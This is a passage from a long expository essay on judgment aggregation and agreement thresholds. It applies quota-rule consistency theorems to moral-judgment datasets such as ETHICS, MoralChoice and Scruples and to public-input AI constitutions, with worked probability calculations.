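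Giving some judges more weight does not help much. As List explains in his review, later theorems show that for many agendas the only methods left are dictatorships, in which the group adopts one member's views, and other degenerate methods.

Allowing gaps in the group's judgments does little on its own to widen the choice of methods. Dietrich and List, in *Judgment aggregation without full rationality*, drop the requirement that the group decide every claim and ask only that it accept whatever follows from the claims it has accepted. They still require the group to judge claims separately and by the same standard, and to adopt its members' views when these are identical. For most agendas with real logical connections, the only methods that qualify are oligarchies, in which the group accepts a claim exactly when every member of some fixed subgroup accepts it. If all judges count equally,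 the subgroup is everyone, so the method is unanimity.

A group that uses an 80% threshold leaves some questions open and does not always accept the logical consequences of the answers it has given. It has to allow both if it is to treat claims separately and judges equally without requiring unanimity.

These results assume that any combination of consistent views might occur, but some groups disagree in a more orderly way. Suppose judges differ only in how strict they are about lying. They can then be lined up from strictest to most lenient so that, on every claim, those who accept it are all on one side and those who reject it are all on the other. List shows that majority voting then gives consistent results, because the majority always agrees with the judge in the middle, whose views are consistent. With an odd number of judges, it also decides every claim. The three judges in the original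 example of the lie can't be lined up this way because they disagree about both a principle and a fact. Moral disagreements often have more than one source.

Another option is to stop treating claims separately, for instance by letting the accepted premises settle the conclusion. This can fill the gaps, but it gives judges a reason to misreport their views. Suppose the original three judges vote by majority on the rule and the fact, and derive the verdict from the results. Judge 3 accepts the fact but rejects the rule, and does not want the group to condemn the lie. Judge 3 can block that verdict by pretending to reject the fact. Dietrich and List proved that a method is immune to this kind of manipulation if and only if it treats claims separately and extra support never counts against a claim, conditions that quota rules meet.

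Some methods that consider claims together still have the original problem. For example, a group might accept a majority-supported claim only if no other majority-supported claims jointly undermine it. Douven and Romeijn prove that no such refinement works if it is purely formal, meaning that it ignores what the claims are about and the order in which the group considers them. Their proof uses a group in which every two members disagree about something, and an agenda that contains every combination of the disputed claims. Suppose the method accepts a claim that one judge rejects. For every other judge, there is a claim of the same form which that judge rejects, and a formal method must accept those claims too. If the group also accepts the conjunction of all the claims it accepts, it accepts something that no member believes, which is a contradiction in Douven and Romeijn's model. With a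 purely formal method, such a group can avoid this only by requiring unanimity.

### Suspending judgment or deciding

The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors called completeness "a strong and unnatural assumption". He argued that neither a person nor a group needs a view on everything, and that the impossibility theorems depend on requiring one. This is plausible as an account of belief. If a group splits six to four over whether a lie was wrong, either verdict would attribute to the group a view that many members reject, so "no view" describes its position more accurately.

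List and colleagues discuss several ways of understanding sentences on which competing standards disagree. If consequentialist and duty-based theories disagree about whether an act in a trolley problem was wrong, and nothing makes one theory the correct one, then perhaps the claim that it was wrong is neither true nor false. Or there may be a correct answer that people cannot identify, as the philosopher Timothy Williamson holds about vague words such as "bald". More investigation might close the gap left by a threshold rule if there is a correct answer, but would not if the claim is neither true nor false.

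They also describe the view that an act in a moral dilemma can be both right and wrong. Low thresholds produce this result. If a group of ten judges needs only three votes to accept a claim, it accepts both "wrong" and "not wrong" whenever "wrong" gets three to seven votes. A threshold of eight gives neither verdict in exactly those cases.

When a threshold rule gives no verdict, this is easier to defend as a lack of knowledge than as a lack of truth. All ten judges accept that the lie was either wrong or not wrong, so the group accepts this too, although it accepts neither alternative. Someone who doesn't know the answer can reasonably take the same position, just as you can be sure that a coin landed heads or tails before you look. But if there is no truth about whether the lie was wrong, it is less clear why "wrong or not wrong" should be true. Critics have raised this objection against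 the corresponding theory of vague language.

The main argument for completeness is practical. List points out that an agenda often consists of the questions a group needs to settle. A court, for example, has to find the defendant liable or not liable. Under a threshold of eight out of ten, any three judges can prevent the group from accepting a claim, which may lead to stalemate. List suggests that such a rule might suit bodies with a strong culture of consensus, such as the UN Security Council. Still, he thinks the case for consistency is stronger, because contradictory judgments cannot guide a decision and a group that holds them cannot properly justify its decisions to the people affected.

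However, a decision-maker does not always need the group to take a view. A school could punish a lie only if at least eight of its ten panel members agree that the lie was wrong. In the example, the panel has no view, so the pupil goes unpunished. This differs from declaring the lie not wrong, even though the pupil is treated the same way. The panel's accepted claims stay consistent, and its records show that the case was contested. The school can defend its policy by pointing to the harm of punishing people unfairly.

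That solution fails when someone needs the verdict itself. It also doesn't supply the missing conclusion. The person who was lied to could ask why the panel accepts the rule and the fact but not what follows from them. The panel could only reply that the eight members who accept the rule are not the same eight who accept the fact.

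## How builders of moral datasets apply agreement thresholds

When the builders of a moral dataset delete items that fall short of an agreement threshold, people who use the dataset cannot see which questions divided the annotators. How much disagreement this hides depends on the threshold, how many people judge each item, which answers they can choose from, and which topics the builders avoid from the start.

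### How ETHICS selects its examples

Hendrycks and colleagues collected the ETHICS dataset in spring 2020 to test how well language models predict ordinary moral judgments. It contains more than 130,000 examples in five parts: justice, deontology (duties and the excuses for not meeting them), virtue ethics, utilitarianism and commonsense morality.

Much of the selection happened before anyone voted. The writers were English-speaking workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and they first had to pass a qualification test. For the commonsense part, each worker wrote one short scenario in which the narrator does something clearly wrong and another in which the narrator does something not clearly wrong. The researchers, not the voting threshold, kept out divisive topics such as mercy killing and capital punishment. They avoided asking about these topics because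 they did not want models to classify "ambiguous moral dilemmas".

Other workers then relabelled the examples. Five workers judged each justice, deontology and short commonsense example, and the researchers kept it if at least four agreed. In a deontology example, workers might judge whether "the neighbors don't walk their dog" is a reasonable excuse for refusing to walk a dog. If three called it unreasonable and two reasonable, the researchers would drop the example.

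The virtue part has a smaller panel and a stricter rule. Three workers read each scenario and considered ten character traits, of which one fitted the scenario, one came from a contrasting scenario, and eight were chosen at random. A trait stayed in the dataset only if all three agreed about it.

In the utilitarian part, a worker ranked scenarios by how pleasant they would be for the person in them, and seven others then compared each neighbouring pair. The researchers say they threw out sets with "substantial disagreement", but they required only a majority to agree with the ranking, so a comparison could pass if four of the seven workers (57%) agreed.

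About half of the commonsense part consists of longer stories from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers comment with their verdicts and upvote other readers' comments. Hendrycks and colleagues added up the upvotes for each verdict and kept stories with at least 100 votes, at least 95% of them for the same verdict. They also removed highly sexual or political stories, then dropped some of the rest to balance the two verdicts.

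An 80% majority is thus enough for a short scenario but not for a long story. The researchers kept about 1,000 divided stories in a separate set, without verdicts, to test whether models can recognise disagreement. The vote on these stories was nearly even, with 40% to 60% on each side. Stories with a majority of more than 60% but less than 95% are in neither set.

### What "clearly wrong" means

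For the commonsense labels, workers judge whether the narrator *clearly* should not have done something, so the two labels are "clearly wrong" and "not clearly wrong". The second label covers both acts that are obviously fine and acts that are debatable. If five workers all consider a lie borderline, they can unanimously label it "not clearly wrong", and it passes the filter.

The effect resembles a default verdict of "not wrong", except that each worker applies it before voting. High agreement on "not clearly wrong" is therefore weaker evidence that people find an act acceptable than it seems. This may affect few examples, since the writers were trying to produce clear cases. But the distinction is easy to lose, and Hendrycks and colleagues sometimes shorten the labels to "wrong" and "not wrong", including in their instructions to the language model GPT-3.

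According to its documentation, the ETHICS dataset is for assessing everyday ethical understanding, not moral dilemmas or scenarios on which people significantly disagree. The documentation also describes the dataset as large enough to test what a model knows about ethics but too small to teach a model ethics properly. Using ETHICS to show that a model can handle controversial questions goes against its builders' advice.

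The documentation gives no discard rate, and the researchers did not save the raw data. Nobody can work out from the published dataset how many examples the four-out-of-five rule removed, or whether the removed examples were badly written or morally difficult.

### Datasets that keep ambiguous cases

*Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) introduced MoralChoice, a survey for language models. Each scenario offers two actions. In the low-ambiguity group, one action is acceptable and the other breaks a moral rule. For example, a driver approaching a pedestrian can slow down or accelerate. The researchers had GPT-4 write 1,142 of these scenarios and removed duplicates and incoherent ones. Three annotators then judged whether one action was clearly preferable, with the majority deciding, and 687 scenarios remained.

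The researchers built the high-ambiguity group without a vote. They wrote 100 scenarios in which both actions are open to objection, used another language model to expand these into 2,000, and removed duplicates and incoherent scenarios, which left 680. In one, a terminally ill mother in constant pain asks for help to end her life, which is the kind of case that Hendrycks and colleagues avoided.

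These scenarios were written to be ambiguous, but annotators weren't asked to judge them and might have largely agreed on some. When annotators found a scenario ambiguous that was meant to be clear, Scherrer and colleagues removed it instead of moving it to the ambiguous group. MoralChoice therefore keeps hard cases only if its builders expected them to be hard.

Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2021) kept disagreement in the data for *SCRUPLES*. They collected 32,766 stories from the same Reddit forum that supplied the long stories in ETHICS, and recorded how many people gave each verdict. Each story's main label is the verdict with the most votes, but the counts show how much support the others had.

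A comment with 500 upvotes counts 500 times in ETHICS but once in Scruples, where each judgment is a comment replying directly to the story. Scruples' method prevents a few popular comments from deciding the result, but it leaves fewer votes. Half of the stories in Scruples have eight judgments or fewer, so the vote shares give only a rough idea of what the whole forum would think.

Scruples also allows more answers. A commenter can blame the story's author, the other person, everybody or nobody, or ask for more information. The last option, which a two-way label lacks, separates people who think the story leaves out something important from those who understand it and disagree about the morals.

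Lourie and colleagues discarded many posts, but they did not reject any for having divided verdicts. In a sample of 625 posts they checked by hand, 56% were unsuitable, for instance because they were deleted or too short.

A second part of Scruples contains 10,000 pairs of actions, such as asking a mother to quiet her toddler in a library and putting parsley on a roommate's eggs. Five workers chose the less ethical action in each pair, and the dataset includes the vote counts. The researchers had already used agreement to vet the workers, with a statistical method that rates people's reliability by how well their answers match those of others. This helps exclude careless workers, but it might also exclude careful ones with unusual moral views.

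| Dataset | Panel | Threshold | What happens to rejected items | Published discard rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS: justice, deontology, short commonsense | 5 workers | 4 of 5 | discarded | none |
| ETHICS: virtue | 3 workers | 3 of 3 | trait discarded | none |
| ETHICS: utilitarianism | 7 workers | majority | set of scenarios discarded | none |
| ETHICS: long stories | at least 100 votes | 95% | discarded, except about 1,000 nearly even splits | none |
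| MoralChoice: low ambiguity | 3 annotators | majority | discarded | 40%, including duplicates and incoherent scenarios |
| MoralChoice: high ambiguity | no vote | none | duplicates and incoherent scenarios discarded | 66%, none by vote |
| Scruples: stories | usually a few commenters (median 8) | none | no rejection for disagreement | 0% for disagreement |
| Scruples: pairs of actions | 5 workers | none | no rejection for disagreement | 0% for disagreement |

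The thresholds in the table are hard to compare because the panels differ in size. Suppose 90% of a population would give the same answer to a question, and the judges are an independent random sample of that population. At least four of five judges will agree about 92% of the time, and all three judges on a panel of three will agree about 73% of the time. But a panel of 100 will reach 95% agreement only about 6% of the time. The 95% rule for long stories is therefore far stricter than the 80% rule for short ones, even though the two percentages may sound close.

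### Recent practice

Some newer work builds on these datasets and so inherits their filters. For a 2026 study, Machidon and colleagues took 100 examples from each part of ETHICS, choosing ones that seemed to depend on moral considerations and not just on facts or wording. Their sample could not include examples that had failed the original four-out-of-five test.

Their own rule, a majority of three annotators, was much weaker. Each question had only two possible answers, so there was always a majority when all three annotators answered. The rule could remove an example if an answer was missing, but not because annotators disagreed.

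Machidon and colleagues used a majority label for verdicts but preserved disagreement about the reasons for them. In the commonsense part of the dataset, annotators who judged an act morally wrong could choose one or more of ten principles to explain why, including harm, honesty and keeping promises. The researchers kept all of these choices because they considered the variety of reasons part of what they were studying.

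Other recent researchers have looked for disagreement. *MoralReason* (2025) uses only the high-ambiguity scenarios from MoralChoice, and Russo and colleagues (2025) compare models with the distribution of human judgments on each dilemma. High-agreement filtering is one of several options, but anyone who reuses ETHICS still depends on decisions its builders made in 2020.

### Why principles are harder to combine than cases

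AI developers have also used public input to choose general principles for their models. Contradictions, which rarely arise in a collection of unrelated stories, become a problem again with these principles.

Suppose a dataset labels it wrong for a woman to lie to her sister, and not wrong for a man to keep some money he found. These verdicts are logically independent, so any combination of them would be consistent. Someone with a particular theory of honesty might find the pair strange, but that theory isn't in the dataset. If all the items are independent in this way, a bare majority is enough to prevent contradictions.

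A principle applies to every case that fits its description, including cases that other principles also cover. Consider these three claims:

- A chatbot must always give the most truthful answer.
- A chatbot must always give the least scary answer.
- The most truthful answer to this question is not the least scary one.

Any two can be true together, but all three cannot, because the chatbot can give only one answer. The threshold therefore has to be above two thirds. With more principles, or with conditions on when each applies, a conflict can involve more claims and require a higher threshold. Principles that rank values can also produce voting cycles, as rankings of stories can.

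### Choosing principles by public vote

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public participation in technology. Anthropic was then training its Claude models partly with a constitution, a written list of principles. In this method, a grading model compares two responses and picks the one that better fits a given principle. The experimenters wanted to replace the company's list with one drawn from the public.

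They recruited 1,002 US adults who were roughly representative in age, gender, income and region and already somewhat familiar with generative AI. The participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and can add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements, and moderators kept 275. The moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive material and statements that this kind of training could not implement, such as "The AI should report illegal activity". These exclusions did not depend on the cutoff, as with the topics that ETHICS avoids.

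Polis then sorted the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns, and each statement received a score called group-aware consensus:

*score* = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees).

The score multiplies the two groups' shares of agreement, which are estimated from the votes, and runs from 0 to 1. This makes it hard for one group to outvote the other. If 98% of one group and 60% of the other agree with a statement, it scores 0.588. That is below the 0.723 that the experiment effectively required, even though the statement has 79% support overall if the groups are the same size.

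The researchers set that cutoff to match the length of Anthropic's own constitution, not from a theory of how much agreement is enough. They counted 95 distinct ideas in the constitution and took the 95 highest-scoring public statements. They wanted the two lists to be comparable, and thought training was more likely to work with a list of similar length. If Anthropic's constitution had contained more ideas, the public list would have included statements with less support.

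A score of 0.723 means that at least 72.3% of each group agrees, since neither share can exceed 100%. If support is equal in the two groups, about 85% of each agrees. If every participant had voted on every statement and held consistent views, then by List's result on smaller contradictions, 72.3% support would rule out contradictions among up to three accepted statements, and 85% among up to six. But participants typically voted on only a few dozen of the 275 statements.

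Ruling out every contradiction might require a much higher threshold. For an agenda of 275 yes-or-no questions, only a threshold above 99.6% guarantees consistency however the questions are logically connected. The best-supported statement scored 0.96, or about 98% support in each group if support was equal across groups, so a threshold that strict would probably have left the constitution empty. A lower threshold could be safe if few of the statements were connected, but the researchers selected each statement without considering how it fitted with the others.

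### What happened to divisive principles

Statements that divided the two groups dropped out, including one that AI should put the common good above individual preferences or rights and another that it should put personal responsibility and individual liberty above collective welfare. Both were among 21 examples the researchers wrote to start the voting. Because neither reached the cutoff, the public constitution does not rank the common good against individual liberty, though it has separate principles about encouraging the common good and respecting human autonomy.

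Statements with little support, such as "AI should be an ordained minister", also dropped out. The score counts only agreement, so even overwhelming rejection of a statement would not have put its opposite on the list. ETHICS, by contrast, keeps a scenario that all five workers consider "not clearly wrong" and gives it that label.

The researchers then reduced the list to 75 principles by merging similar statements, so nobody had voted on some of the principles as a whole. One, which combines three statements, is that responses should encourage the common good, inspire peaceful dialogue and help communities flourish together. If each statement had 72.3% support, as few as 17% of people might accept all three. The true figure is probably far higher, because people who like one of these ideas tend to like the others. Still, the separate votes do not show that the combined principle would have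 passed.

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's account of the experiment, the team says it merged statements partly to avoid giving an idea extra weight just because several people had submitted it. Keeping the duplicates might have represented majority opinion better, and the team was unsure it had chosen correctly.

Under the finished constitution, the model should choose the response that is "as truthful as possible" and also the one that is "least scary". Huang and colleagues left such trade-offs to the model and acknowledge that resolving them well will take much more human input.

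The public voted for the model to be truthful and not to be scary. People can consistently endorse both if they treat them as considerations to be weighed, not rules without exceptions, which is how the philosopher W. D. Ross saw many moral duties. Most participants probably had this in mind. But a list of considerations does not settle what the model should do when they conflict, as when a user asks about a frightening diagnosis.

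### Drawing principles from judgments about cases

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a project in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible chatbot responses to each prompt and explained their choices. The best answer to these prompts might be a matter of opinion. A language model then ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. This figure measures how well their views matched OpenAI's document as a model interpreted it, not how much they agreed with one another.

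The largest differences concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI used these differences to draft changes to the Model Spec, some proposed by a researcher and others by a language model. It focused on preferences "shared across the crowd" but gave no numerical cutoff for what counted as shared. It also didn't ask participants to vote on the final proposals, so some participants might have rejected the general rules OpenAI drew from their judgments.

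OpenAI staff then reviewed the proposals, considering matters such as safety policy, practical limits and the risk of large-scale political manipulation. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news summary, OpenAI changed its guidance on political content but did not adopt two popular proposals, on tailored political content and erotica. The company, rather than a voting rule, therefore had the final say. There may be good reasons for this, since participants judged responses one at a time and did not have to consider, for example, how a rule permitting erotica might affect children.

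OpenAI left disagreements among the participants to future research, and accepted that some questions have no single default that will satisfy everyone. *Our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) mentions collective alignment as a kind of public feedback that OpenAI is still investing in.

Another project that OpenAI funded deliberately began with divisive topics. Meaning Alignment's *OpenAI x DFT* reports a trial in which 500 people, sampled to represent the US population, considered questions such as how a chatbot should answer someone who asks for advice about abortion. The organisers tried to identify what they call the participants' "wisest" moral intuitions and combine them into a structure that developers could use to train a model.

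Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) also used contested prompts in *CoVal*, and released the criteria that participants wrote for judging responses. The full version keeps criteria that conflict. A smaller version has four criteria for each prompt, all highly rated and compatible with one another.

Selecting for compatibility deals with contradictions directly, without requiring near-unanimity, but it gives up the principle that each claim should be judged on its own support. If two popular criteria conflict, at least one must be dropped, and someone must decide which. The check applies to one prompt at a time, so criteria chosen for different prompts may still rest on conflicting principles.

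## Whether the guarantee holds for crowdsourced labels

The consistency theorem assumes that the same judges vote on every claim, and few crowdsourced datasets work that way. Its guarantee therefore may not hold for a filter that keeps an item when four of five annotators agree, even though the filter resembles a quota rule with an 80% threshold.

Each annotator usually labels only a small part of the data, mainly because of cost. *Axiomatic Analysis of Aggregation Methods for Collective Annotation* (Kruger, Endriss and colleagues, 2014) points out that getting every annotator to label every item would be very expensive. ETHICS, for example, is far too large for one panel of five to label. In the collection of 35,108 tweets used in *Learning Moral Diversity* (Ren, Mitchell and Roughan, 2026), the average annotator labelled about a seventh of the tweets, and some groups of annotators had few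 or no tweets in common.

### Three unanimous panels

Suppose researchers send three claims to three separate panels of five people.

| | Claim | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Panel 1 | Anna's lie was wrong | 5 of 5 |
| Panel 2 | Ben's lie was wrong | 5 of 5 |
| Panel 3 | The two lies were not both wrong | 5 of 5 |

The three claims cannot all be true, yet all of them pass, even if the threshold is unanimity. None of the 15 people has contradicted themselves, because each answered only one question.

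Their unstated views could be consistent too. Perhaps everyone on Panel 1 condemns only Anna's lie, everyone on Panel 2 condemns only Ben's, and everyone on Panel 3 excuses both. The contradiction then comes entirely from having different panels judge different claims. If all 15 people had judged all three claims, only five would have condemned Anna's lie and only five Ben's, so even a bare majority rule would have given a consistent result.

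### Shares of the panel and shares of the pool

*Quota Rules for Incomplete Judgments* (Terzopoulou, 2020) extends the theorem to judges who leave some questions blank. The result depends on whether a claim needs a fixed number of votes or a share of the votes cast.

One of Terzopoulou's examples concerns a college board deciding whether to offer fruit and whether to buy it from each of the only two possible suppliers, farm A and farm B. Suppose the board has 100 members. Eighty answer only the question about farm B, which they reject. The other 20 reject farm A, accept farm B and want fruit. Among those who answered each question, 100% reject farm A, 80% reject farm B and 100% want fruit. An 80% threshold therefore commits the board to offering fruit while rejecting both suppliers.

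Requiring a fixed number of votes avoids this. If each claim needs 67 votes, however many board members answer, the board rejects farm B and takes no view on the rest. The condition for consistency is the same as when everyone answers, because blank answers can only make it harder for a claim to pass. The thresholds for each minimal inconsistent set *Z* must add up to more than *n*(|*Z*| − 1), where *n* is the size of the whole pool.

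When the threshold is a share of those who answered, Terzopoulou replaces each claim's threshold with its minimum support, the smallest number of votes with which it could pass. The minimum supports must add up to more than *n*(|*Z*| − 1), unless some claim in the set can never pass. A claim and its negation are an exception. Because the same people answer both, any majority of the panel is enough to prevent a single item from receiving two opposite labels.

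Panels of five drawn from a pool of 100 annotators fall far short of the guarantee's condition. With a threshold of four votes out of five, each claim has a minimum support of four, so three clashing claims have a combined minimum of 12, but the guarantee requires more than 200. Requiring unanimity raises the total only to 15. To meet the condition with an 80% threshold, each panel would need at least 83 of the 100 annotators.

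A small annotator pool prevents only some contradictions among unanimously supported claims. Machidon and colleagues had three annotators from a pool of five judge each item. If each annotator is consistent, two incompatible claims could not both win unanimous support, because that would take six people. But three claims could all win it even if they are jointly inconsistent, as long as any two are compatible. This would take nine votes, and the five annotators can supply ten, since each can accept two of the three claims.

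Terzopoulou also states that simple majority voting, in which a claim passes if more people accept it than reject it, is inconsistent on every agenda once people may leave blanks. This is too strong, because a contradiction among unrelated claims would have to involve a claim and its negation, and they cannot each have more votes than the other. But if even two claims are connected, consistency is no longer guaranteed. Suppose two claims are incompatible, two judges accept the first and skip the second, and a third judge rejects the first and accepts the second. The first claim passes by two votes to one and the second by one to zero. If everyone had answered both questions, the two claims could not both have passed.

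### The odds with random panels

The separate panels above were chosen to produce a contradiction. Panels drawn at random from one population will usually avoid one, and the binomial distribution gives the probability that they will.

Take three claims that cannot all be true, each held by two thirds of a population. This is the highest support all three can have if everyone is consistent, and it means that each person accepts exactly two of them. Now draw a separate random panel of five for each claim, and assume the panels are independent. The chance that exactly *j* members of a panel accept its claim is

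C(5, *j*) × (2/3)^*j* × (1/3)^(5 − *j*),

where C(5, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* people from five. This gives 80/243 for three acceptances, 80/243 for four and 32/243 for five. Adding up the outcomes that meet each threshold, and cubing the result because three independent panels must all reach it, gives:

- **Majority:** each claim passes with probability 192/243, or 79%, and all three pass 49% of the time.
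- **Four of five:** each claim passes with probability 112/243, or 46%, and all three pass 10% of the time.
- **Unanimity:** each claim passes with probability 32/243, or 13%, and all three pass 0.2% of the time.

If one random panel of five judged all three claims, a majority rule would produce the contradiction 37% of the time and a four-of-five rule never would.

Under the four-of-five rule, the chance that three clashing claims all pass is also at most 10%, as long as the panels are random and each person's views are consistent. The chance is lower when support is uneven. If 90%, 60% and 50% of people hold the three claims, all three pass about 6% of the time.

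The filter achieves this mostly by deleting items rather than by choosing labels that fit together. When support is equal, all three items survive, each with one label or the other, only about 13% of the time. In at least three quarters of those cases, their labels contradict one another.

Contradictions among more claims are more likely to pass the filter, because each claim can have more support. The next table again uses independent panels of five and the highest level of support that all the claims can share when each person is consistent.

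| Clashing claims | Support for each | All pass: majority | All pass: four of five | All pass: unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 3.5% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 66.7% | 49% | 10% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 75% | 65% | 16% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 80% | 74% | 22% | 0.4% |

Larger panels make the guarantee much more likely to hold if the threshold is high enough, because their vote shares stay close to those of the population, whose views obey the theorem. With panels of 100 and a threshold of 80, a claim held by two thirds of people passes roughly one time in 400, and three such claims all pass less than one time in ten million. With a bare majority threshold, larger panels make the guarantee less likely to hold, since each of the three claims becomes almost certain to pass.

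The public constitution that Huang and colleagues assembled is closer to the large-panel case. Each of 1,002 people voted on a few dozen of the 275 statements, so each statement received more than 100 votes on average.

All of these figures depend on the panels being random draws from one population. On Reddit, readers choose which stories to comment on, and those drawn to a story about a wedding may have different moral views from those drawn to one about an office. If panels differ systematically, there is no ceiling below 100%, as the three unanimous panels show. Overlap between panels should help, because an annotator who has accepted two of the three claims will, if consistent, reject the third.

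### Annotators who contradict themselves

The theorem also assumes that judges are consistent, though List's weaker guarantee only needs them to avoid small contradictions.

When the same judges vote on every claim, even that is stricter than necessary. Suppose *k* clashing claims each get at least *m* votes from *n* judges. The judges then cast at most *k*(*n* − *m*) rejections. Every judge who avoids the contradiction rejects at least one claim, so at least *n* − *k*(*n* − *m*) judges must have accepted all *k*. With five judges and a threshold of four, at least three judges must contradict themselves for the panel to accept two clashing claims, at least two for three claims, and at least one for four. One careless annotator therefore cannot make the panel accept the rule, the fact and the claim that the lie was not wrong.

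It is harder to establish how often annotators contradict themselves, but there is evidence on how often they change their answers. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people online which of two patients should receive a kidney. Participants answered 60 such questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the questions appeared in every session, with the patients and their features in a different order, and three of those six were meant to be controversial.

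On controversial questions, people departed from their own usual answer about 10% to 18% of the time. In the second study, which had 82 participants, they did so 1% of the time or less on uncontroversial questions. Misclicks are an unlikely explanation, because the second study asked people to confirm each choice and they changed it in fewer than 2% of cases.

People can change their minds without contradicting themselves, but a dataset that combines their answers from different days treats those answers as a single view. Suppose each person rejects exactly one of three claims that cannot all be true, a third of people reject each claim, and each recorded answer has an independent 15% chance of being the opposite of the person's usual one. If the same five people judge all three claims and four must agree to accept a claim, the panel accepts all three about 1.3% of the time. This would be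 impossible if their answers were consistent. If a separate panel of five judges each claim, all three are accepted about 5% of the time. That is lower than the earlier 10% for consistent answers because random changes also move support for each claim from two-thirds toward one-half.

The assumption looks much safer for items that nearly everyone agrees on. If other moral questions resemble the kidney choices, high-agreement filtering tends to remove the items on which people's answers are least stable.

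### What connects one moral story to another

None of this matters if the items have no logical connection, and most of the stories in ETHICS have none.

Items that seem to contradict each other are often consistent. Hendrycks and colleagues label "I broke into a building" as wrong, although a firefighter might do it to save someone. They assume ordinary circumstances unless the text describes others, so a second item that excuses the firefighter would not contradict the first.

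Some parts of the dataset contain connected items. For each virtue scenario, the same three workers judged all the candidate traits, and a trait was accepted only if all three agreed. If "honest" and "dishonest" were both candidates, both could be accepted only if all three workers contradicted themselves. The theorem therefore applies in full to these scenarios.

The rankings by pleasantness avoid contradictions differently. The relabelling workers compared only neighbouring scenarios in each set. If they agree that the first is more pleasant than the second, and the second more pleasant than the third, the ranking implies that the first is more pleasant than the third, a comparison they never made. The ranking cannot contain a cycle, but it could include a comparison that most people would reject.

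General principles create more logical connections between labels. A dataset contradicts itself if it accepts "every lie told for money is wrong" but labels a particular lie told for money "not wrong". The story stipulates that the lie was told for money, so annotators don't vote on that, and the conflict involves two claims instead of the three in the running example. If the same panel judges both claims, requiring a bare majority could therefore be enough to avoid the contradiction. If separate panels judge them, the chance that both labels pass a four-of-five filter is at most 3.5%.

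### Treating like cases alike

A dataset with no stated principles can still be unfair in a way that resembles a contradiction. Most people think that if one lie was wrong, a lie that was worse in every respect must have been wrong too.

*A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning* (Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues, 2024) uses a precise version of this idea from legal theory. It describes each case by a set of features and specifies which values of each feature favour which verdict. Once a court has decided a case, the same verdict is required in any case where every feature favours that verdict at least as strongly. A set of decisions is inconsistent if one decision requires the opposite of the verdict reached in another.

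Suppose Anna told a lie that gained her £10 and hurt nobody, while Ben told one that gained him £1,000 and got a friend fired. Gain to the liar and harm to others both count towards "wrong", so a dataset that labels Anna's lie "wrong" and Ben's "not wrong" violates the constraint. The contradiction then affects new cases, as *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) illustrates with a pair of conflicting court decisions. A lie that gained £100 and caused mild embarrassment would have to be labelled both "wrong", because it was worse than Anna's, and "not wrong", because it was less bad than Ben's.

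Courts can handle such conflicts. *When Precedents Clash* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2024) models how the rank of a court and the date of a decision can determine which precedent prevails. Panels of crowd workers have no such ranking, and a later panel has no special authority over an earlier one.

If everyone agrees which features matter and in which direction, every conflict of this kind involves just two verdicts, so a bare majority of a common panel is enough to prevent it. But people often disagree about that. Once "Ben's lie was at least as bad as Anna's" is open to dispute, it forms a minimal inconsistent set with the verdicts "Anna's lie was wrong" and "Ben's lie was not wrong". Preventing a conflict among these three claims takes a threshold above two thirds. Adding Carla's lie, and the claim that it was at least as bad as Ben's, makes a chain of four claims from "Anna's lie was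 wrong" to "Carla's lie was not wrong". A threshold of four votes out of five on a common panel still prevents this conflict, but a chain with one more comparison needs a higher threshold.

The constraint can also be too strict, because features interact. Van Woerkom and colleagues repeat an older example in which rain and heat may each be a reason not to go jogging, but together are a reason to go. Some apparent conflicts in a moral dataset may also be due to interacting features.

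### How often a filtered dataset could contradict itself

Van Woerkom and colleagues measured how many cases in several datasets satisfy the constraint. In records of 5,873 people who had been arrested, labelled by whether they reoffended within two years, only 8% of cases satisfied it. When the researchers relabelled a simplified version of the data with a fixed rule for predicting reoffending, 100% satisfied it.

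None of their datasets contains moral verdicts, and reoffending is an event rather than a judgment, so these percentages are weak evidence about ETHICS. The more useful finding is that one unusual label can conflict with a large number of others. A 49-year-old woman with no previous offences and a minor charge did reoffend. Under the constraint, everyone at least as high-risk as she was should have reoffended too, so her record conflicted with those of 2,296 people who had not.

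A trivial lie labelled "wrong" could do the same to a moral dataset, and high-agreement filtering is good at preventing that. If 5% of people would condemn the lie, at least three members of a random panel of five would condemn it in about one panel in 860, but at least four would do so in only about one in 33,000.

Near-duplicates are probably a more common source of conflict. Suppose two items describe the same act in slightly different words, everyone would judge them alike, and separate panels of five judge each one. The chance that both pass a four-of-five filter with opposite labels depends on how divided people are:

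| Split in the population | Chance of opposite labels |
|---|---|
| 50–50 | 7% |
| 70–30 | 3% |
| 90–10 | less than 0.1% |

ETHICS avoids divisive topics, so most of its near-duplicates should be closer to the bottom row, and contradictions between its labels are likely to be rare. The main reason, though, is that ETHICS uses separate, uncontroversial stories. There would be far more opportunities for contradiction in a dataset of principles, or of closely related cases on a divisive topic.

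### Keeping connected items on one panel

If the same judges label every claim and each judge is consistent, a four-of-five rule still prevents contradictions among up to four claims, and a 95% rule prevents them among up to nineteen. When the panel changes from claim to claim, the rule only makes contradictions less likely, and how much less likely depends on how the annotators were recruited.

The 95% rule for the long stories in ETHICS does not provide the stronger guarantee, because different readers vote on different stories and the totals count upvotes rather than people. A reader who upvoted three comments with the same verdict was counted three times, and a reader could also upvote comments on both sides.

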